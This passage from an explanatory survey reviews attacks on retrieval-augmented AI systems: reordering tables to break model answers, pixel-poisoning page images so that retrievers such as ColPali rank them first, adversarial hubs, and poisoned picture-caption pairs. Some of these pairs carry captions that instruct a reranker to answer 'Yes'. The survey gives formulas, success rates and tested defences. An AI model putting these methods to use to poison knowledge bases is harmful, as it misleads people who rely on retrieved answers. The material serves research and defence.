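P_r and P_c reorder the rows and columns, and L is a loss that rises as the model becomes less likely to give the correct answer. A table with eight data rows and eight columns has about 1.6 billion arrangements, too many to try one by one. The researchers therefore let the program mix rows and columns in fractional amounts, so it can use the model's gradients to find changes that increase the loss. A penalty pushes the fractions towards 0 or 1, and a matching algorithm then picks the nearest arrangement of whole rows and columns. The search takes about 10 seconds per question on one A100 processor.

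The method needs the model's parameters, so the researchers used it on ten open models. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, both since replaced, they instead tried random orders and an evolutionary search, which keeps the most damaging arrangements and varies them. Gemini 2.5 scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the correct one, without seeing the table. On a sample of 500, its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.85. The test sets below are WTQ, which contains general tables, and TATQA, which draws on financial reports.

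| Model and test set | Original order | One random order | Worst of 20 random orders | Optimised order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, WTQ | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TATQA | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o, WTQ | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, TATQA | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5, WTQ | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

(The last column shows the gradient method for the open models and the evolutionary search for GPT-4o and Gemini.)

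The drop after a single random reordering is the most informative result because it doesn't depend on picking the worst of several attempts. A model's answers can vary between runs, so the worst of 20 attempts would probably score lower even if the table stayed the same, and the researchers don't report scores for repeated runs on an unchanged table. The effect also depends on the questions. On FeTaQA, a third test set made up mostly of lookups, one random reordering reduced GPT-4o's score only from 0.94 to 0.90.

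Changing the columns usually did more damage than changing the rows. Reversing the columns cut GPT-4o's WTQ score to 0.82, while reversing the rows cut it to 0.91. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because reordering columns changes the sequence inside every row, while reordering rows leaves each row's text intact.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly named the sports competition with the highest average attendance in a table. After the reordering, it copied out the table with errors and never named the competition. Its attention to the cell with the right name (the weight it gave that part of the input) fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level. It also gave more weight to the link between the end of one row and the start of the next, which are neighbours only because the table has been turned into a line of text.

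An attacker can reorder a table to make the model's answer wrong, but can't choose which wrong answer it gives. The optimised version of the attack also requires knowing the question in advance, though a variant that doesn't need the correct answer still reduced Qwen2.5-14B's score on WTQ to 0.28. A supplier who wanted its price list to be hard to query could put the columns in an unusual order without making the list false.

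### Text filters and retrieval indexes

Of these three problems, a text filter has a realistic chance of detecting only the planted instructions, because their wording has to make a model act. Feng and Pan optimised their instructions so that models would obey them, and did not test them against a filter. A filter is unlikely to detect a false value such as 1,000,000, which looks like any other number, or the hidden claim about a certificate, which is an ordinary sentence. It is also unlikely to detect that a table or slide has lost its structure, because the author openly wrote every word in it.

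Prism compares the extracted text with the displayed page, which can expose false values and reversed slides. This comparison can't detect a reordered table, because the person and the model receive the same unusual order. Prism also doesn't address errors in reading pictures of tables.

Of the success rates in this section, only those for Feng and Pan's vector-database agents come from an index. Li uploaded or imported every file and argues, but didn't test, that a bad document in a shared index could mislead other users. Dong and colleagues put each table directly in the model's input. In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (2025), Castagnaro and colleagues did target the loaders that bring documents into RAG systems, and they called for protection against hidden content during ingestion.

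*Confundo* (2026) points out that splitting can break up a planted text, so results from uploaded files may not carry over to an index. A long instruction is more likely to be broken up than a number in a single cell, which will probably stay whole. Splitting also changes which rows of a table reach the model together, so an order optimised for the full table may lose its effect. The loss of the pressure limit doesn't depend on splitting. If the extractor skips the footer, the limit never enters the index, so no question can retrieve it.

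## Can a doctored page image get itself retrieved?

In page-image retrieval, an attacker who has a copy of the retrieval model can change a page's pixels so that the page ranks first for questions chosen in advance. Making one page rank first for every question is much harder, at least against retrievers built for documents.

Harrow Pumps would need such an attack to rank its price list above a competitor's, or to have one of its pages retrieved when an employee asks about something unrelated, such as the travel policy. It doesn't need one for questions about its own invoice.

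### How a retriever scores a page

Some page-image retrievers, such as DSE (Document Screenshot Embedding), combine the embeddings of a page's patches into a single vector. They score the page by the cosine similarity between its vector and the question's, just as a text retriever scores a passage.

ColPali, whose design ColQwen2 follows, keeps the patch embeddings separate. It also computes an embedding for every token of the question. Its score, called MaxSim, is

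s(Q, D) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

qᵢ is the embedding of token i in the question, dⱼ is the embedding of patch j on the page, and their dot product measures how similar they are. For each token, the retriever finds the most similar patch, and it adds up these highest similarity scores.

Suppose the question has only two tokens, "filter" and "price", and the invoice only three patches:

| Token | Filter row | Table headings | Blank corner | Best match |
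|---|---|---|---|---|
| filter | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| price | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The page scores 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. If an attacker alters the blank corner so that it matches both tokens at 0.6, the score stays at 1.6, because better matches exist elsewhere on the page. A retriever that averaged over the patches instead of taking the best one would raise the page's score from 0.87 to 1.17. MaxSim therefore ignores a patch that matches everything moderately well, and rewards a page only if it has a strong match for each token. (In a real model the patches are not independent, because the encoder lets the whole page influence each patch's embedding.)

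Qiao and colleagues checked which patches the tokens match in practice. For a question about the services of a health organisation, the token "health" matched the patch just above the printed word, and "provide" matched, among others, a patch of white background. They also trained a version of ColPali that uses one vector per page. It averaged 55.9 on their retrieval benchmark, against 83.0 for their ColPali with MaxSim. Operators thus have a reason unrelated to security to choose MaxSim, although it needs more storage and usually makes searches slower.

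### Pixel poisoning

In January 2025, Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, tested whether an attacker could push an irrelevant page up the rankings of DSE and ColPali. Their attack is white-box. It starts with a screenshot x and a loss L that falls as the page's embedding moves closer to those of the target questions. The gradient ∇L shows how a change in each pixel would affect the loss. The program moves the pixels a small step α in the direction that lowers it:

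x ← clip(x − α · sign(∇L))

The clip function keeps every pixel within the valid brightness range. The program repeats this step 3,000 times, which takes about 10 minutes for DSE and 20 for ColPali on one H100 processor.

Zhuang and colleagues tried three versions, which damage the page in different ways.

| Method | What changes | How the page looks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The page's own pixels | Obvious patches of distortion |
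| Noise | A layer of noise added to the page | Blurred, as if it had not finished loading |
| Mask | Only a margin around a smaller copy of the page | Intact but smaller, with a patterned border |

An attacker can limit the damage by changing only the most influential pixels at each step or by using a narrower margin.

The collection held about 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages. To make the attack difficult, the researchers started from the 100 pages that ranked lowest for the test questions. When they targeted groups of ten similar questions known in advance, all three methods ranked the doctored page first for every question, with both retrievers and every starting page.

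When the attacker knew the questions in advance, the attack needed little visible change to the page. In another test with one starting page, the doctored page ranked in the top five for every question when the attack changed only 0.5% to 1% of the pixels at each step, or used a margin of 3%. The attack needed smaller changes to fool ColPali than DSE, so ColPali's MaxSim scoring gave no protection in this test.

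The researchers then optimised a single page on about 30,000 training questions and tested it on 3,610 others from the same source. They let the attack change every pixel, or used a large 20% margin. The table gives the percentage of unseen questions for which the doctored page reached each part of the ranking.

| Retriever and method | First | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE, direct | 11.8 | 32.4 | 41.9 | 70.0 |
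| DSE, noise | 11.4 | 31.9 | 41.0 | 69.0 |
| DSE, mask | 10.8 | 30.9 | 40.0 | 68.0 |
| ColPali, direct | 10.3 | 20.5 | 26.4 | 52.0 |
| ColPali, noise | 2.1 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 27.9 |
| ColPali, mask | 2.7 | 6.8 | 9.9 | 28.3 |

In the best-known result, one doctored screenshot reached DSE's top ten for 41.86% of questions. A RAG system that passes only three or five pages to its model would include the doctored page less often. The changes to the image at this setting are also easy to see, and the success rate on unseen questions fell when the changes were lighter. Zhuang and colleagues state in their abstract that these rates exceed those of equivalent attacks on text-only retrievers, but their experiments include no text retriever.

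The page was less reliable in collections it was not made for. The researchers inserted a page optimised on the Wikipedia questions into the ten datasets of ViDoRe, the benchmark that Qiao and colleagues used. On DSE, the page reached the top five results for 69% of questions about one set of documents and 53% about a set of infographics, but for no more than 1% about financial reports or French-language reports. Adding 100 doctored pages, each made for a different cluster of questions, raised the rate on most datasets. For documents about AI, the rate rose from 4% to 54% on DSE and from 12% to 30% on ColPali.

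### A page that must also change the answer

Zhuang and colleagues tested only the retrieval condition and did not give the page to a model that answers questions. In *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025; journal version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), Shereen, Ristea and colleagues tried to meet both the retrieval and generation conditions with a single image. Their attacker has sample questions, answers and page images resembling those in the target system, and adds one image, I′, to the knowledge base.

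The attacker divides the questions into targets q⁺, each with a malicious answer a⁺, and all others q⁻, each with its correct answer a⁻. The combined loss is

L = λ_R · L_R + λ_G · L_G

The retrieval loss L_R is the image's similarity to the other questions minus its similarity to the targets:

L_R = Σ s(q⁻, I′) − Σ s(q⁺, I′)

It falls when the image moves towards the targets and away from everything else. The generation loss L_G uses cross-entropy (CE), which is low when the VLM considers the desired answer likely:

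L_G = Σ CE(VLM(q⁺, I′), a⁺) + Σ CE(VLM(q⁻, I′), a⁻)

The second sum trains the image so that the system still answers other questions correctly if it happens to retrieve the image for them. When the system retrieves several pages, the attacker also includes random pages in the VLM's input. In the experiments, λ_R was 2 and λ_G was 1, so retrieval had twice the weight.

The program calculates how each pixel affects the combined loss, then changes every pixel's brightness slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this 250 times and keeps each pixel within 8 brightness levels, out of 255, of its original value, so the page looks almost the same as the original. The update rule printed in the paper adds the sign of the gradient, which would raise the loss that the attacker wants to minimise. This is probably a misprint, since the results make sense only if the rule subtracts it.

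Shereen and colleagues used two datasets from ViDoRe. One has 100 questions and 1,000 page images about AI, and the other has 52 questions and 1,538 images from restaurant companies' sustainability reports. They tested three retrievers:

- **CLIP**, an older model with 0.4 billion parameters, made for matching pictures with short descriptions.
- **GME**, a 2.2-billion-parameter model whose training included document pages, with one vector per page.
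- **ColPali**, with 3 billion parameters and MaxSim.

The VLMs were SmolVLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B, all small models. The system normally passed only the top-ranked page to the VLM. For each pair of retriever and VLM, the researchers attacked one question in the AI dataset from five different starting images. The ranges below cover the three VLMs.

| Retriever | Doctored page ranks first | Doctored page in top five | Similarity to the false answer |
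|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89–1.00 |
| ColPali | 0.40–0.60 | 0.80–1.00 | 0.55–0.80 |
| GME | 0.60–0.80 | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |

Each figure comes from only five runs, so a rate of 0.60 means three successes. On the sustainability reports, all three retrievers ranked the doctored page first every time. They never ranked it first for unrelated questions.

The last column gives the average similarity between the VLM's answer and the attacker's answer, as measured by a separate embedding model, not the share of attacks that succeeded. Images that had no effect on the VLM already scored about 0.46. Two answers to the same question tend to share most of their words, so "the filter costs 85.00" would score as similar to "the filter costs 58.00" even though only one is true. ColPali's lowest score, 0.55, is therefore weak evidence that the VLM repeated the false answer. GME's scores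 are much stronger evidence.

Shereen and colleagues also calculated these similarity scores after forcing the doctored page to be the only page in the VLM's input. The scores measure the image's effect once the retriever has found it, not how often the whole attack would work.

Controlling more than one question made retrieval harder. In one test, the attacker wanted the reply "I will not reply to you!" to five related questions. The page ranked first for 80% to 88% of them on CLIP, but for only 12% to 24% on ColPali and GME. On GME with InternVL, the forced page also moved the answers to unrelated questions strongly towards the same refusal. In a test with two unrelated questions and a different false answer for each, the page ranked first for both on CLIP and for 40% to 60% on the other two retrievers.

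### Without a copy of the models

These results are for an attacker with access to both the retriever and the VLM. Shereen and colleagues also repeated the attack with less access, using one question. The table gives averages or ranges across the models.

| Models used to make the page | Ranks first | Similarity to the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct retriever and correct VLM | 0.40–1.00 | 0.55–1.00 |
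| Correct retriever, different VLM | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Different retriever, correct VLM | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Different retriever and different VLM | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Several of each, including the correct ones | 0.00–1.00 | 0.47–0.81 |
| Several of each, without the correct ones | 0.00 | 0.47 |

The attack did not transfer to unseen models. When only the retriever matched the target system's, the page ranked first but did not change the answer. When only the VLM matched, the page could change the answer but never ranked first. Optimising against several models at once helped only if they included the target models, and even then the page ranked first in two of five runs on ColPali and in none on GME.

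A much simpler method worked better. The researchers asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (which newer models have since replaced) to draw an image that the system would retrieve for a given question and lead it to a given false answer. The request named the dataset, the retriever and the VLM, but the image generators had no access to the retriever's or the VLM's parameters.

Gemini's images ranked first in every attempt on CLIP and GME and in three of five on ColPali, where the best white-box attack did equally well. They rarely changed the answer, with similarity scores between 0.40 and 0.55. GPT-5's images ranked first in only one or two of five attempts but were better at changing the answer, with scores between about 0.6 and 0.9.

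Shereen and colleagues attribute this partial success to the words printed in the images, which both the retriever and the VLM can read. The method resembles PoisonedRAG but uses an image instead of text. Anyone who opens the image can read the false claim, but making the image takes no technical skill. When a single image had to serve five questions, it ranked first only 1% of the time.

### One page for every question

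A page that ranked first for every question and made the model refuse to answer would make a RAG system useless. Shereen and colleagues optimised a page to do both, using 80% of the questions in each dataset, and tested it on the other 20%. The target reply was again "I will not reply to you!" The results for the AI documents were as follows:

| Retriever | Right page ranked first before the attack | Doctored page ranks first | Doctored page in top five |
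|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.21 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| ColPali | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.05–0.06 |
| GME | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.13–0.19 |

On the sustainability reports, the doctored page ranked first for 71% to 73% of questions on CLIP, 4% to 5% on ColPali and none on GME. When the attack failed, retrieval was usually the reason. When the researchers forced the page into the input, the VLMs gave the refusal almost word for word in most combinations. But even without the attack, CLIP ranked the right page first for only about a fifth of the questions, so few operators would choose it for documents.

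The doctored page on CLIP is an adversarial hub. A hub is an item whose embedding is close to those of very many queries, so a retriever returns it for unrelated searches. Some items become hubs by accident, but Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* how to turn any image or sound recording into one.

Their method needs a sample of n typical queries. The attacker scales each query's embedding to length 1 and takes the average, which gives a central point c:

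c = (1/n) Σ E(q) / |E(q)|

The attacker then looks for a small change δ to an image g that brings it as close as possible to this centre:

maximise cos(E(g + δ), c), subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel

The calculation takes little computation because it compares the image with a single point instead of every query. The main test used 25,000 captions as queries to search a collection of 5,000 photographs. On ImageBind, a model that matches several kinds of media, a hub made from 100 captions ranked first for more than 21,000 of the queries, while the most frequent natural hub ranked first for 102. The limit ε was 16 brightness levels, but with a limit of 8 the hub still ranked first for 63% of queries.

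Such hubs work because models of this kind place texts and images in separate regions, which is known as the modality gap. On ImageBind, the average similarity between a photograph and its correct caption was 0.311. Zhang and colleagues could alter an image so that its average similarity to all the captions was 0.392, so the hub was usually closer to a caption than that caption's own photograph was. When the queries were also images, the attacker had no such gap to exploit, and the hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries, although it still reached the top ten for 88%.

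A hub pushes the right item out of first place without removing it from the results. The share of captions for which the correct photograph ranked first fell from 48.4% to 10.9% after the attack, but the share with it in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. The attack would therefore harm a system that passes one image to its model far more than one that passes ten.

An attacker can also limit a hub to one subject by averaging only queries about that subject. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the captions by meaning, the hub ranked first for every caption in its own group and for 8.6% of the others. A supplier might prefer this version because a page that appears only for questions about pump prices would attract less attention than one that appears for every question. Hub detection is also less effective against it.

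Attackers without access to the target model had mixed results. Hubs made on three other models ranked first for 76% to 77% of captions on ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT, which share most of their visual design, but for no more than 0.2% on two less similar models. A hub made by sending 100,000 test queries to the target model ranked first for at most 5% of captions. On an image-search application from the vector-database company Pinecone, a hub made on a public version of CLIP ranked first for 7.5% of searches and in the top five for 31.7%. Zhang and colleagues ran all these tests on photographs and sound, not document pages.

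Shereen and colleagues plotted the embeddings from their three retrievers, and the plots help to explain why ColPali and GME withstood the universal attack. On CLIP, questions and page images formed two distinct clusters, so an attacker could move an image's embedding into the middle of the questions. ColPali and GME showed no such separation, so no single region was close to every question.

MaxSim accounts for part of ColPali's resistance. When the researchers replaced the best match for each token with the average match, the doctored page ranked first for 25% of questions instead of none. But GME resisted just as well with one vector per page, so an operator doesn't need MaxSim for this protection. ColPali also adds special tokens to each question and matches them to patches too, which Qiao and colleagues suggest may make its ranking more robust than DSE's.

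### Why the two studies disagree about ColPali

Zhuang and colleagues got a page into ColPali's top ten for more than a quarter of unseen questions, while Shereen and colleagues call ColPali robust against universal attacks. Several differences between the experiments made success more likely for Zhuang and colleagues.

| | Zhuang and colleagues | Shereen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the change to a pixel | Only the valid brightness range | 8 of 255 levels |
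| Steps | 3,000 | 250 |
| Questions used to make the page | About 30,000 | About 80 |
| Must the page also change the answer? | No | Yes |
| Main measure | Top ten | First place |
| ColPali version | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Result on unseen questions | 10.3% first, 26.4% in top ten | 0% first, 5–6% in top five |

The limit on pixel changes is probably the most important difference. An attacker who is free to ruin a page's appearance can move its embedding much further. The number of questions matters too, since a page made from 80 examples may work on those but not on others. Shereen's program also had to use part of the small change it was allowed to meet the generation condition.

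The results are closer on what appears to be the same dataset, the documents about AI. Zhuang's page reached ColPali's top five for 12% of the questions, compared with 5% to 6% for Shereen's. Zhuang's had the advantage of unlimited pixel changes, although it was made for Wikipedia questions rather than these. ColPali therefore seems hard to attack with a clean-looking page that must work for every question, and easier to attack if the attacker doesn't care how the page looks.

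### Three defences and the attacker's response

Shereen and colleagues tested three defences against their white-box attacks. The simplest is to retrieve more pages, so that the VLM sees correct pages beside the doctored one. They first raised the number of retrieved pages from one to five. They then gave the attacker a tenth of the knowledge base and let them build a new image for a system that retrieves five pages. The figures show how similar SmolVLM's answers were to the attacker's.

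| Attack and retriever | One page retrieved | Five pages, original attack | Five pages, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, CLIP | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.57 |
| One question, ColPali | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| One question, GME | 0.56 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| All questions, CLIP | 0.93 | −0.02 | 0.54 |
| All questions, ColPali | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| All questions, GME | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

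The adapted attack recovered more than half of its effect on CLIP. On GME, the defence stopped the attack on one question, and adapting didn't help the attacker. The ColPali figures are hard to use because the attack on one question had already failed without the defence, and the 0.98 conflicts with the main results, in which the doctored page never ranked first. The 0.98 may come from a test with forced retrieval.

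In the second defence, a VLM judges whether the retrieved image is relevant to the question, whether the answer is relevant, and whether the answer agrees with the image. The table shows how often each VLM judge accepted the answer as relevant in attacks on one question.

| Judge | Original attack | Attack adapted to a different judge | Attack adapted to this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
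| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| SmolVLM | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

An attacker who knows which judge a system uses can add its verdict to the loss and almost always pass its check. Shereen and colleagues conclude that a judge doesn't make the system more robust. However, attacks adapted to one judge didn't mislead the others in their tests, so a good judge that the attacker can't identify may still help.

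However, these tests may have been too easy for the judge. Failed attacks score near −0.1 in the table of retrieved pages, but 0.46 when the target is a plausible false answer. This suggests that the defence tests used the fixed reply "I will not reply to you!", which any judge should find irrelevant. A wrong price for a filter would be relevant and would agree with the doctored page. The paper also does not report how often the judges reject good answers from a clean system.

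The third defence rewrites each question before retrieval, in case the attack depends on its exact wording. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for this and did not adapt the attack to it. In attacks on one question, the doctored page still ranked first every time on CLIP and in four of five runs on GME. On ColPali, the rate fell to one in five. This fits the way MaxSim works, since it matches each new word in the question to a patch separately. Rewriting did not affect the universal attack on any retriever.

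Shereen and colleagues expect a system could detect the doctored image by answering from each retrieved page separately and taking a majority vote, because the attacker adds only one image. They did not test this, and they note that such methods can slow the system and make ordinary answers worse.

### Newer retrievers and ordinary files

Other models have overtaken the retrievers in these studies. *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* (2025) names ColQwen3-4B as the best performer on ViDoRe. In October 2026, *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* reported attacks on two newer models, Tomoro-ColQwen3-8B and ColQwen3.5-4.5B. Those attacks reconstruct pages from the stored embeddings, so they don't show whether a doctored page would rank highly. But both models are public, so an attacker has the access that the white-box methods need. Both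 also score pages by MaxSim, so the ColPali results are a better guide to them than the CLIP results.

*Vis-Poison* (August 2026) describes an attacker who adds one image per question, as in Shereen's targeted attack. The attacker also wants the image to look natural, pass a forgery check and receive a harmless caption if software describes it. A natural-looking image might get past a reviewer who would reject one of Zhuang's distorted screenshots.

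Like the altered scans and watermarks, hidden pixel changes have to survive ingestion. The Zhuang and Shereen teams both put their finished images straight into the collection, and Shereen's team leaves the effect of JPEG compression to later work. The retriever may change the pixels too. Tomoro-ColQwen3-8B, for example, works from a resized copy of every page.

An attacker can design images to withstand some of this processing. Zhang and colleagues did so for compression, blurring, colour changes and similar alterations, and their hubs still ranked first for 24.6% of captions on ImageBind. The pages that GPT-5 and Gemini drew should be less sensitive to such changes, because they rely on printed words large enough for a model to read.

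## Can pictures and their captions or metadata plant false answers?

Yes, when a system stores pictures together with text, an attacker can tamper with either or both. The picture can get an entry retrieved while the caption supplies the false answer, or the caption can do both while an unaltered picture makes the entry look genuine. The newest of these attacks alters only the picture.

### Two halves of one entry

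Suppose the company that buys from Harrow Pumps keeps a parts catalogue for its assistant. Each entry pairs a photograph with a caption, such as "Harrow pump seal, maximum pressure 10 bar". Because CLIP and similar models embed pictures and text in the same space, the system can compare a typed question with the photograph, the caption or both. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, write the combined score as

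s(q, I, t) = α · (E(q) · E(I)) + (1 − α) · (E(q) · E(t))

Here q is the question, I is the picture and t is its text. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the picture counts.

If a system ranks by pictures alone (α = 1), the caption doesn't affect retrieval, but the VLM may still read it once the system has fetched the pair. Harrow could submit a photograph that ranks well and change "10 bar" to "16 bar" in the caption without affecting the ranking. An attacker can thus meet the retrieval condition with one half of the pair and the generation condition with the other, avoiding the conflict that can arise when a single text must meet both.

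### One question, or all of them

*MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues) first tested such pairs in February 2025. Users typed questions, and CLIP ranked the pairs by their pictures. In some tests, a VLM reranker then judged whether each of the five retrieved pairs was relevant and kept the best one or two.

To attack a single question, the researchers had a GPT-4 model invent a wrong answer and write a caption for it. An image generator then drew a matching picture. In their example, the question is what colour dress a singer wore at a gala. The right answer is black, and the attacker adds a captioned picture of her in a white dress. The attacker needs to know the question but doesn't need access to the models. In a stronger version, the attacker has access to the retriever and adjusts the picture's pixels to move its embedding closer to the question's.

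The table shows results for 125 questions from MMQA, a set of questions about captioned pictures. LLaVA was both the reranker and the model that answered the questions.

| Attacker's access | Reranker | Poisoned pair reaches the VLM | Attacker's answer | Correct answer (before attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.0% | 22.4% | 41.6% (59.2%) |
| None | Reads picture and caption | 55.2% | 40.0% | 33.6% (56.8%) |
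| Retriever | None | 88.8% | 56.8% | 11.2% (59.2%) |
| Retriever | Reads picture and caption | 74.4% | 48.8% | 19.2% (56.8%) |

Reranking helped the attacker who had no access. The drawn picture often did not rank first but reached the top five, and the reranker then moved it up, probably because the attacker had written the caption to suit the question.

A small part of the attack's success is coincidence. When the researchers paired false captions with blank pictures, the system never retrieved these pairs, yet 5% to 9% of its answers still matched the attacker's.

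The attack did much worse on WebQA, a larger set of questions about web pictures. When the attacker had access to the retriever, the poisoned pair reached LLaVA 99.8% of the time, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 23% of questions. WebQA systems pass two pairs to the model, and Ha and colleagues think the genuine pair gave it a chance to recover. Even before the attack, the system answered only 26% of the questions correctly.

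Ha and colleagues then tried to make the system answer every question wrongly. They started with a picture of random noise and altered it to move its embedding towards the average of all the questions, much as Zhang and colleagues did with their hubs. They wrote a caption saying that the picture was relevant to any query and telling the reranker to answer "Yes". Without a reranker, five of these picture-caption pairs reduced LLaVA's accuracy on MMQA from 59.2% to 8.8%. Adding a reranker did not help, because the system retrieved only five pairs and the poisoned ones could fill every place, leaving almost no genuine pairs to choose from.

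An attacker with access to the retriever, reranker and answering model needed only one picture-caption pair, designed to make the system reply "sorry". When the same VLM did the reranking and answering, accuracy on WebQA fell from between 21% and 26% to below 1%, and accuracy on MMQA fell to between 1.6% and 23.2%. The attack was weaker when LLaVA was the reranker and Qwen-VL-Chat gave the answers, even though the attacker had optimised the picture for that combination. WebQA accuracy fell from about 21% to 11.0% when the reranker read only the pictures and to 5.8% when it also read the captions, while MMQA accuracy fell by less than five percentage points.

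Here, "all questions" means only those in the test task, because the attacker's formula adds up the loss over them. These results therefore don't show what happens with new questions, though Zhang's hubs suggest that a picture near the centre would also rank well for those on CLIP.

Rewording the question before retrieval had little effect on either attack. When the attacker had access to the retriever and the system had no reranker, the attacker's answer still appeared 51.2% of the time, compared with 56.8% without rewording. A filter that rejects pairs whose picture and caption don't match, set to reject 5% of genuine pairs, caught no poisoned ones. This is unsurprising for the single-question attack, because the attacker generates each picture from its caption. A detector that combined odd wording with signs of altered pixels, also set to flag 5% of genuine pairs, caught 10.4% of the poisoned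 pairs made without model access. It caught 3% to 4% of those aimed at all questions, so it was no more likely to flag them than genuine pairs.

### Copying the user's photograph

*POISONED-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, March 2025) presents an attack on systems in which the question includes a picture. For example, a user might upload a photograph of the White House and ask which building it shows, and the attacker wants the system to answer "Buckingham Palace". The retriever combines the uploaded picture and the typed words into one embedding and compares it with the embeddings of stored picture–text pairs.

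Liu and colleagues divide the poisoned pair according to the two conditions. The retrieval part consists of a picture and a copy of the question. The generation part is a false description, which GPT-4o rewrites until it produces the wrong answer in a test. There are two ways to choose the picture:

- **Dirty-label:** the attacker uses the picture from the user's question. This needs no access to any model, but a moderator could notice that the picture and description disagree.
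- **Clean-label:** an image generator draws a picture that fits the false description. The attacker then changes its pixels, by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, until the pair's embedding resembles the question's. This needs access to the retriever.

The researchers tested 50 questions from each of two large collections, InfoSeek and OVEN, and added five pairs per question. They used eight VLMs, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced. The table compares the results with those of Ha and colleagues.

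| Attack | Access to models | Pairs added | Collection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha, one question | None | 1 per question | Pairs linked to MMQA questions | Attacker's answer 22–46% |
| Ha, one question | Retriever | 1 per question | Same | Attacker's answer 38–57% |
| Ha, all questions | Retriever | 5 in total | Same | Accuracy falls to 9% |
| Ha, all questions | Retriever, reranker and answering model | 1 in total | Same | Accuracy falls to 2–23% |
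| Liu, dirty-label | None | 5 per question | InfoSeek (481,782 pairs); OVEN (335,135 pairs) | Attacker's answer 98%; 94% |
| Liu, clean-label | Retriever | 5 per question | Same | Attacker's answer 90%; 86% |

(The ranges for Ha and colleagues cover both VLMs with and without a reranker. The last of their attacks uses one VLM as both reranker and answering model.)

Liu's attack adds five pairs to a system that retrieves three, while Ha's single-question attack adds one, so Liu's higher rates don't mean that a larger collection is easier to poison. When the system retrieved more than five pairs, clean-label success fell sharply, but dirty-label success stayed above 80%.

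Liu's attacker also knows much more about the question and can copy the user's exact picture, which gives the closest possible match. Having that picture is plausible if customers upload a manufacturer's stock photograph, but nobody could copy an engineer's new photograph of a worn seal in advance. Knowing the question's exact wording matters less, since 76% of the attacks still succeeded on both collections when the researchers left the question text out of the dirty-label pair.

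The defences affected the clean-label and dirty-label attacks differently. Rewording the question reduced clean-label success on InfoSeek from 94% to 74%, but dirty-label success only from 98% to 95%, because the picture still matched. Removing exact duplicates did nothing against the clean-label attack, in which every picture is different. It cut dirty-label success to 54% on InfoSeek and 78% on OVEN by leaving only one poisoned pair per question. The check compared cryptographic hashes, so an attacker could easily avoid it by changing a single pixel in each copy.

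Liu and colleagues also tried retrieving by picture or text alone, using 20 questions from each collection. On InfoSeek, text-only retrieval reduced dirty-label success from 100% to 40%, but it also reduced accuracy without an attack from 95% to 15%. Retrieving by each separately and combining the results gave 60% accuracy, but the attack still succeeded 85% of the time.

Another defence used an image generator to clean every picture in OVEN. It lowered the clean-label attack's success rate by 66 points but barely affected the dirty-label attack, which has no pixel changes to remove. The cleaning took about 23 hours on four A100 processors, and accuracy without an attack fell from 82% to 70%.

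### A false caption on an unchanged picture

Many organisations control their pictures more tightly than the words attached to them. A shop may take its own product photographs but let sellers fill in the descriptions. News archives collect captions from many people, and Office files have document properties and alternative text that few readers look at.

Edemacu and Shokri's attack, released in March 2026, changes only this metadata. The attacker looks for a text t that solves

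maximise E(q) · E(t), subject to E(I) · E(t) ≥ τ

GPT-4.1 mini writes several captions that contradict the right answer in a neutral, factual tone. The attacker's program discards any that are too far from the picture to pass a consistency check with threshold τ, then keeps the one closest to the question. Edemacu and Shokri call the attack black-box, but this selection step needs an encoder, so an attacker who doesn't know the target's retriever has to substitute another model.

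They added one false caption per question. The following results are for MMQA with LLaVA as the answering model and one retrieved pair.

| Retriever | Right picture retrieved before attack | False caption retrieved | Correct answers before → after | Counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 96.5% | 40.4% | 59.6% → 41.3% | 40.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 97.8% | 43.5% | 59.1% → 38.7% | 40.1% |
| FLAVA | 69.1% | 38.3% | 47.8% → 34.3% | 36.6% |
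| SigLIP | 15.2% | 86.5% | 37.8% → 11.3% | 73.3% |

The paper's best-known figure, a success rate of about 91%, comes from a system that used SigLIP with another answering model, BLIP-2. Before the attack, SigLIP found the right picture for only 15% of the questions, too few for practical use. With CLIP or OpenCLIP, the attack's success rate on MMQA was between 40% and 53%.

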